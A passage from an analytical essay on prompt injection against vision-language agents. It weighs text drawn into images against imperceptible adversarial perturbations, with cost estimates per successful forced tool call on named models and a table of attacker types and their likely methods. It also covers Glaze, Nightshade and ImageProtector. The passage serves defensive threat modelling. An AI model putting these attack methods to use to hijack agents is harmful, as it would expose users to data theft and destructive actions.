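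Google's findings are some evidence that attackers really aren't using imperceptible perturbations. If attackers on the open web had barely adopted data-theft prompts that they could copy from published research, few are likely to have adopted techniques that require surrogate models and gradients.

### Spammers who put text into pictures

Criminals have put text into images before to get past filters. By the mid-2000s, spam filters had become good at spotting suspicious words, so spammers selling pills and promoting cheap shares began sending their messages as pictures. Recipients could still read the advertisement, but the email contained little or no suspicious text for the filter to detect. By late 2006, image spam was a large share of all spam.

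Filter makers responded with OCR. Spammers then scattered dots over their pictures, tilted the letters and added patterned backgrounds. People could still read the text, but OCR often couldn't. Spammers also made small random changes to each copy so that filters couldn't recognise a picture they had already blocked. These changes were invisible or nearly so, but the spammers didn't compute them to steer a model, so they weren't perturbations in the sense used here. Image spam declined after 2007, as filters relied more on other signs, such as the reputation of the computer that sent the message.

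Text filters for AI assistants could also push attackers toward images. Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements and invisible characters from emails before an assistant reads them. That would stop many of the injections in the surveys, but not an instruction inside an attached picture. The phishing campaigns that Barracuda and Sublime describe still hide their text in the email's code, which suggests that filters haven't yet made this method unprofitable.

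The comparison with spam is limited because a spammer needed a picture that people could read and software couldn't, while an injection has to be legible to the model. The dots and tilted letters that defeated OCR could also stop a model from reading the instruction, much as heavy blur did in Cisco's tests. Distorting the text therefore works only on a model that reads better than the filter's OCR.

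### Artists who perturb their own pictures

Perturbations are already in wide use outside research, though for a different purpose. In 2023, a team at the University of Chicago released Glaze, a program for artists who don't want image generators to imitate their style. Glaze makes a copy of an artwork in a different style, then alters the original until an image encoder produces similar numbers for both:

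minimise over δ: ‖ Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_T) ‖²

subject to d(x, x + δ) ≤ p.

Here x is the artwork, x_T the restyled copy and Φ the encoder. The function d estimates how different two pictures look to a person, and p is the maximum difference allowed. This is nearly the same problem as making an encoder mistake a panda for a dog, and differs mainly in that Glaze limits the estimated visible difference instead of the change to each pixel value. A generator trained on the altered pictures learns the wrong style.

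Nightshade, which the same team released in 2024, does more damage to the generator. It alters pictures of dogs, for example, so that a model trained on enough of them draws a cat when asked for a dog. In the team's tests, about 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight image generator.

The artist chooses a picture and a strength setting, and the program does the optimisation. People have downloaded these tools millions of times, so the mathematics is no barrier once somebody has packaged it in a program. A seller who wanted a shopping agent to misidentify a product could use a similar program just as easily, if someone built one that worked on the agent's model.

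Many artists perturb their own work to protect their income, but they do it to interfere with training rather than to inject instructions. Their aim is closer to a false description than to a command. An artist doesn't need every picture to succeed and will seldom find out whether one did. An attacker who wants a repository deleted needs an exact output from a model that is already trained, and packaging the attack can't produce that output if the underlying attack doesn't work.

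Someone would also have to keep testing a tool for attacking closed models and updating its surrogates, because the success of a transfer attack can change sharply from one version of a commercial model to the next. Glaze's makers, by contrast, could develop their tool against public image generators. Criminals do pay for maintained tools, as the subscriptions on the forums show, but none of the four generators that Proofpoint lists makes images.

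## Which attackers would choose which attack?

Someone who wants a repository deleted has no particular reason to care how the instruction reaches the model, so the choice between rendered text and a perturbation should depend on how much effort each takes, how often it works and how likely somebody is to notice it. Two papers written before today's agents existed argue that, by these criteria, real attackers rarely have a reason to use perturbations.

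### The cheapest method that works

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product that would be worth attacking only with changes nobody could see, and found none. Researchers had often justified work on perturbations by imagining an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which would work in any light and from any angle and require no knowledge of machine learning.

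Their other cases follow the same pattern. People who stream boxing matches illegally have to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but their viewers put up with strange cropping or a film of a television screen. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can design the picture from scratch. These examples weaken the argument for perturbations even in content moderation, where they looked most useful. Someone posting a forbidden picture may be able to crop or distort it until the model misses it, as long as the audience can still see what it shows.

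Gilmer and colleagues concede that a subtle attack is easier to deny and may work for longer undetected, but they argue that attackers can usually do without these advantages. If an agent reads a stranger's scan, the stranger can write the command in the margin, just as someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. They found no case involving gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI-related harms. They then obtained data from a security company whose software uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the software could not confidently classify 9,000 phishing pages, so human experts had to judge them. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the software's training data. In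 a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old evasion tricks.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing and used no gradients. An attack that needs few queries can therefore still take a lot of human work, which research papers rarely measure. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

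### Why past behaviour is an imperfect guide

The phishing sample consists of pages that received borderline scores from the detector. A good gradient attack would make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so that page would never have reached the experts. The sample is therefore strong evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody was using gradient attacks. The researchers accept that they can't prove nobody was, and they acknowledge on their conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients.

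Old tricks were also enough because the defences of 2022 did not stop them. Spammers moved their text into pictures only after word filters improved, and a similar improvement in defences could make perturbations worth the effort.

Attackers' access to models has also changed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about network intrusion detectors, calls gradient attacks impractical partly because outsiders can neither see a detector's weights nor query it. But anyone can query a commercial vision-language model for a few cents or download the weights of an open one. The economic argument still holds, though it has to use current prices.

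### What each attack costs

An attacker who spends C on each attempt, and succeeds with probability p, pays C/p per success on average. If a success is worth V, and a person or filter stops an otherwise successful attack with probability d, the expected profit from one attempt is

V · p · (1 − d) − C.

The tests by Chen and colleagues give enough detail to estimate C for drawn text. With 32 versions of a line per step, the median successful attack took 17 steps on Claude Opus 4.7 (up to 544 queries to the target), 12 steps on GPT-5.5 (up to 384 queries) and one step on Gemini 3.1 Pro (up to 32 queries).

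Each version also needs a call to the model that writes it and another to the model that judges the reply. Chen and colleagues mention substantial costs but give no total, so the following figures rest on assumptions. Suppose all three models charge $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and that each version uses 7,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens across the three calls. One version then costs

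7,000 × $5/1,000,000 + 600 × $25/1,000,000 = $0.05.

Failed searches cost more than successful ones because they use the full allowance of 1,600 queries, or $80. On Claude, 53 of the 100 searches failed, and the successful ones took an average of 20.2 steps, or 646 queries. Including the failed searches, the average number of queries per success was about 646 + (53/47) × 1,600, or 2,450. The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for each model.

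| Target | Queries in the median success | Cost of the median success | Cost per success, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 544 | $27 | $123 |
| GPT-5.5 | Up to 384 | $19 | $111 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Up to 32 | $1.60 | $29 |

Even at double the assumed prices, a successful tool call on the most resistant model costs less than $250. An attacker can also reuse a refined line on other documents, though it works less often there.

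Perturbations cost little to compute. In *Leave My Images Alone*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) spent 10 to 46 minutes of GPU time per image attacking LLaVA-1.5 with full access to its weights. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is $0.50 to $2.30. Bailey and colleagues sometimes needed 12 hours to force a fixed string, which would cost $36 at the same rate.

A transfer attack on a closed model can be cheap per image but very expensive per success. The strongest one that Chen and colleagues built ran 5,000 steps on three open-weight models at once. If that takes ten GPU-hours, which is a guess, each image costs $30. The attack produced no tool calls in 100 attempts on each target, so its true success rate on each is probably below 3%, and a success would cost at least $1,000. It may also never succeed. For a description goal, where transfer attacks often succeed more than half the time,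 a success would cost less than $60 at the same $30 per image.

Labour is probably the larger burden for an attacker using perturbations. Drawing text takes an image editor, and the automated search is a short program that calls three models. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* likewise found that written text was easier to implement and used far less computing. A perturbation requires someone to run the surrogate models, reproduce the target's image processing in differentiable form, and diagnose failures. The poster by Apruzzese and colleagues quotes a view that the optimisation takes few of the resources needed for such an attack, and that most go into building a tool whose attacks are varied and carry no obvious signature.

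Querying a commercial model can expose an attacker, because the provider can see the queries. Shao and colleagues note that commercial services usually limit how fast a customer can send requests and may notice suspicious bulk use. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a spam detector at Facebook whose first layers exist partly to stop attacks that rely on many queries. An attacker who computes a perturbation on his own machine reveals nothing until he uses it, but he could also refine written text privately on an open-weight model and hope that it transfers to the target.

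### Six kinds of attacker

The table gives each kind of attacker's likely choice and the basis for it. Direct evidence of how attackers behave exists mainly for fraudsters and phishers. Most of the other choices are inferred from the attackers' goals and from what works in tests.

| Attacker | Goal | Access | Tolerance for being seen | Likely choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass fraudster | Payments or data from any agent | Own web pages, unknown models | High | Page text, then drawn text | Field surveys for page text, inference for images |
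| Seller | A sale, recommendation or approval | Own photos, public agents to test on | Low | Faint text, or a perturbation for a false description | Inference, with some laboratory support |
| Phisher | Passwords or payments | Emails and fake sites, little feedback | Medium | Hidden text and old visual tricks | Evidence for current methods, inference for images |
| Malicious code contributor | Stolen keys or altered code | Project files, the same coding tools as the victim | High if nobody opens images | Plain drawn text | Inference from a demonstration |
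| Well-funded intruder | One exact action or a lasting false belief | Time, money and perhaps the weights | Very low | Refined text, or a perturbation on a known open model | Inference |
| Image owner | A refusal to analyse a picture | Own pictures, open-weight models | Low | Perturbation | Laboratory tests, with Glaze as a precedent |

A mass fraudster doesn't know which agents will visit his page or what their users have asked, so he needs an attack that works on many models, and rendered text suits this well. A $123 image read by 10,000 agents costs about a cent per agent, and a success rate of a few percent could recover that many times over. The field surveys suggest that fraudsters currently put the text in a page's code, which costs even less than a picture, so they would probably switch to pictures only if that stopped working.

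Sellers have more to lose, because a customer who sees an instruction to an AI agent in a product photograph can screenshot and report it, and the platform may close the seller's account. A perturbation is easier to deny, since the seller can blame image compression. Sellers are therefore the best commercial candidates for perturbations, provided they only want an agent to misjudge what a product is. But they also have cheaper and less risky options, such as flattering photographs, exaggerated descriptions and paid-for false reviews, all of which may influence a shopping agent as well as a person. For attacks that need exact text, such as a particular email address, drawn text did much better than perturbations in the tests on web agents.

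The best evidence about phishers concerns how they evade detectors, not how they might hijack an assistant. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) reports that some security companies now use machine learning to check whether a page looks like a well-known brand's. Phishers therefore already face models that examine images, and the pages from July 2022 suggest that they respond with simple changes. Their pages have to convince a person but don't have to match an original exactly, which leaves plenty of room for visible changes. Phishers also get little feedback, because a blocked email doesn't come with an explanation, so a long search for the right pixels or wording is difficult.

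A malicious code contributor can buy the same coding tool that his victims use and test an image on it as often as he likes. The Ghostcommit demonstration suggests that plainly visible text is enough when reviewers don't open images. If reviewers started opening them, he would want to hide the instruction, but he would still need the agent to write particular code. On a closed model, that need favours faint text over an imperceptible perturbation.

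For a well-funded intruder, V is so large that a cost of $123 or even $10,000 matters little. He has a strong reason to avoid being caught, because that could warn the target and end the operation. This is the attacker most likely to pay a specialist, copy the target's system and test a perturbation for weeks. But spending more doesn't solve the problem of a near-zero success rate, so against a closed model he would probably still use text if he needed an exact command. A perturbation makes more sense if he knows the weights or wants to plant a false belief. He can also attack without an image, for example by stealing an employee's password.

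### Owners who want models to refuse their pictures

People who want to keep models from analysing their photographs have the clearest reason to choose perturbations, because instructions written across a holiday picture would spoil it. They also don't need the model to follow an exact command, since either a refusal or a wrong answer protects the picture.

Shao and colleagues built a tool for this called ImageProtector. The person they want to stop is someone who downloads many pictures and asks an open-weight model who is in them or where they were taken. ImageProtector changes a picture by at most 8/255 so that the model refuses. If R is a refusal, x the picture, Q a set of likely questions and 𝓜 a set of models, the goal is to

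maximise over δ: (1 / |𝓜||Q|) · Σ_M Σ_q p_M( R | x + δ, q )

within that budget.

ImageProtector made six open-weight models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4, refuse 95% of the time on average when the question was known in advance. The rate was 91% when only the question's general theme was known, and 86% when the perturbation had to work for any question about the picture. In this last case, an adaptation of the earlier attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues produced a refusal rate of 51% on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 88% for ImageProtector. A single perturbation optimised for three models at once produced refusal rates of 80% to 90%, though that test used only ten image-question pairs.

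The protection is fragile. Adding a little random noise to the pictures cut the refusal rate on LLaVA-1.5 from over 90% to almost zero. It also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92% to about 80%, which Shao and colleagues consider a serious drawback for the snoop. He could avoid most of that loss by adding noise only when the model refuses, since he can identify protected pictures by the refusals. A perturbation that produced a plausible wrong answer might therefore protect the owner better. Repeated questions also weakened the protection. Refusals fell from 88% to about 70% over several rounds when the tool had prepared the pictures for general questions.

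ImageProtector needs the weights of the models it targets, so it offers no demonstrated protection against closed ones. This is less of a drawback for an image's owner than for most attackers, because the owner can choose the popular open models in advance and benefits even if the perturbation works on only some of them. The popularity of Glaze and Nightshade suggests that many people would use such a tool if someone packaged it well.

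### When a product runs on a public model

Perturbations make the most sense as an attack on a product that runs on an open-weight model the attacker can identify. Such products are now common. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, based on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. The chairs want to limit this use, so their account of the dangers is partly advocacy, but the companies supplied much of the information about what they run.

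IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives figures for Airbnb and DoorDash. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the three companies' uses. Summarising a call doesn't involve pictures, so only some of these systems would let an attacker use an image.

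The attacker first has to find out which model a product uses. Sometimes the company says so. Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash's co-founder publicly praised a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its Composer 2 model. Otherwise outsiders have to guess. The Wire China (2025) describes users linking a coding agent from the startup Cognition to a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, which declined to comment. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that companies can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from, which also hinders an attacker who needs the right weights.

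Knowing the base model may not be enough, because companies like Airbnb customise theirs. The best evidence on fine-tuning favours the attacker, since Schlarmann and Hein's perturbations still worked on fine-tuned versions of the models they had attacked. Larger changes to a model are probably more of an obstacle. Chen and colleagues' perturbations failed on larger models from the same families as two of the models they were optimised on, so an attacker shouldn't expect a shared brand name to help. An attacker with several candidate models could optimise one image for all of them, as ImageProtector does, but a tool call would be harder to trigger across models than a refusal.

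Image processing further reduces the attack's success rate. In Zhu's pet-breed test, the surrogate attack at 32/255 made the model choose a wrong breed 21.6% of the time in the strict variant, less than half the rate in the relaxed variant. A company may also crop, shrink or compress an image in ways that the public code doesn't reveal.

White-box access also helps an attacker who uses text, because he can test thousands of versions of an instruction on his own copy of the model without paying a provider or risking an account. Readable text was enough to make Composer 2 leak secrets in the Ghostcommit tests, so even an attacker with that model's weights would not have needed a perturbation.

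The choice therefore depends on who checks the image. If the two attacks cost about the same, a perturbation is better when

p_pert · (1 − d_pert) > p_text · (1 − d_text).

Suppose rendered text works 90% of the time, and a perturbation works 50% of the time after losses from fine-tuning and image processing. If nobody notices the perturbation, it is the better choice when people or filters stop more than 44% of rendered-text injections (1 − 0.5/0.9). They could easily stop that many at a bank where staff read every document before the agent does, but are unlikely to when an agent collects images from web pages unattended. The 50% is a guess, because nobody appears to have tested a perturbation on a customised commercial product built on open weights.

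### What could change the choice

Better filters for written text would raise d_text and make perturbations relatively more attractive. But on a closed model, a perturbation meant to make the model follow a command has a success rate close to zero, so even a very good text filter wouldn't make it worth using. Attackers would more likely try new wording and, if that failed, might send the instruction through a channel other than images. The shift towards perturbations should therefore appear first in attacks on open-weight products, or in attacks that only need the model to describe an image falsely.

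AI systems that write code reduce the work of building a perturbation attack, which has probably been the main barrier for people without training in machine learning. A coding agent could adapt a published attack to a new open-weight model and work through the errors in its image processing. But AI has also made text attacks easier. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write and judge their injections, and used Claude Code to find the patterns behind the successful ones. They chose Opus 4.6 as the best attacker among the models that didn't refuse the work, so refusals still hinder some attackers. Making the code easier to write doesn't make an existing perturbation transfer any better to other models. An AI system that discovered a much better transfer method would change the comparison far more than one that only helped with the coding.

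Packaged tools could spread either attack to people who don't understand it, and criminals seem willing to use such tools. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that whoever breached several South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026 used an open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. In that case AI helped the attacker break in, and the committee doesn't describe any injected image. Open-weight models would be the natural target for a packaged perturbation tool, because their weights stay the same for as long as a company uses them. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, so an attack on that model would stay useful for a long time.

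A popular tool would also help defenders. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any fixed method of attack produces recognisable examples, which a defender can collect and use for training. The tool's maker would then have to keep changing it, much as spammers varied their pictures. A well-funded intruder who builds a perturbation for one target and uses it once avoids this problem but has to pay for all the engineering himself.
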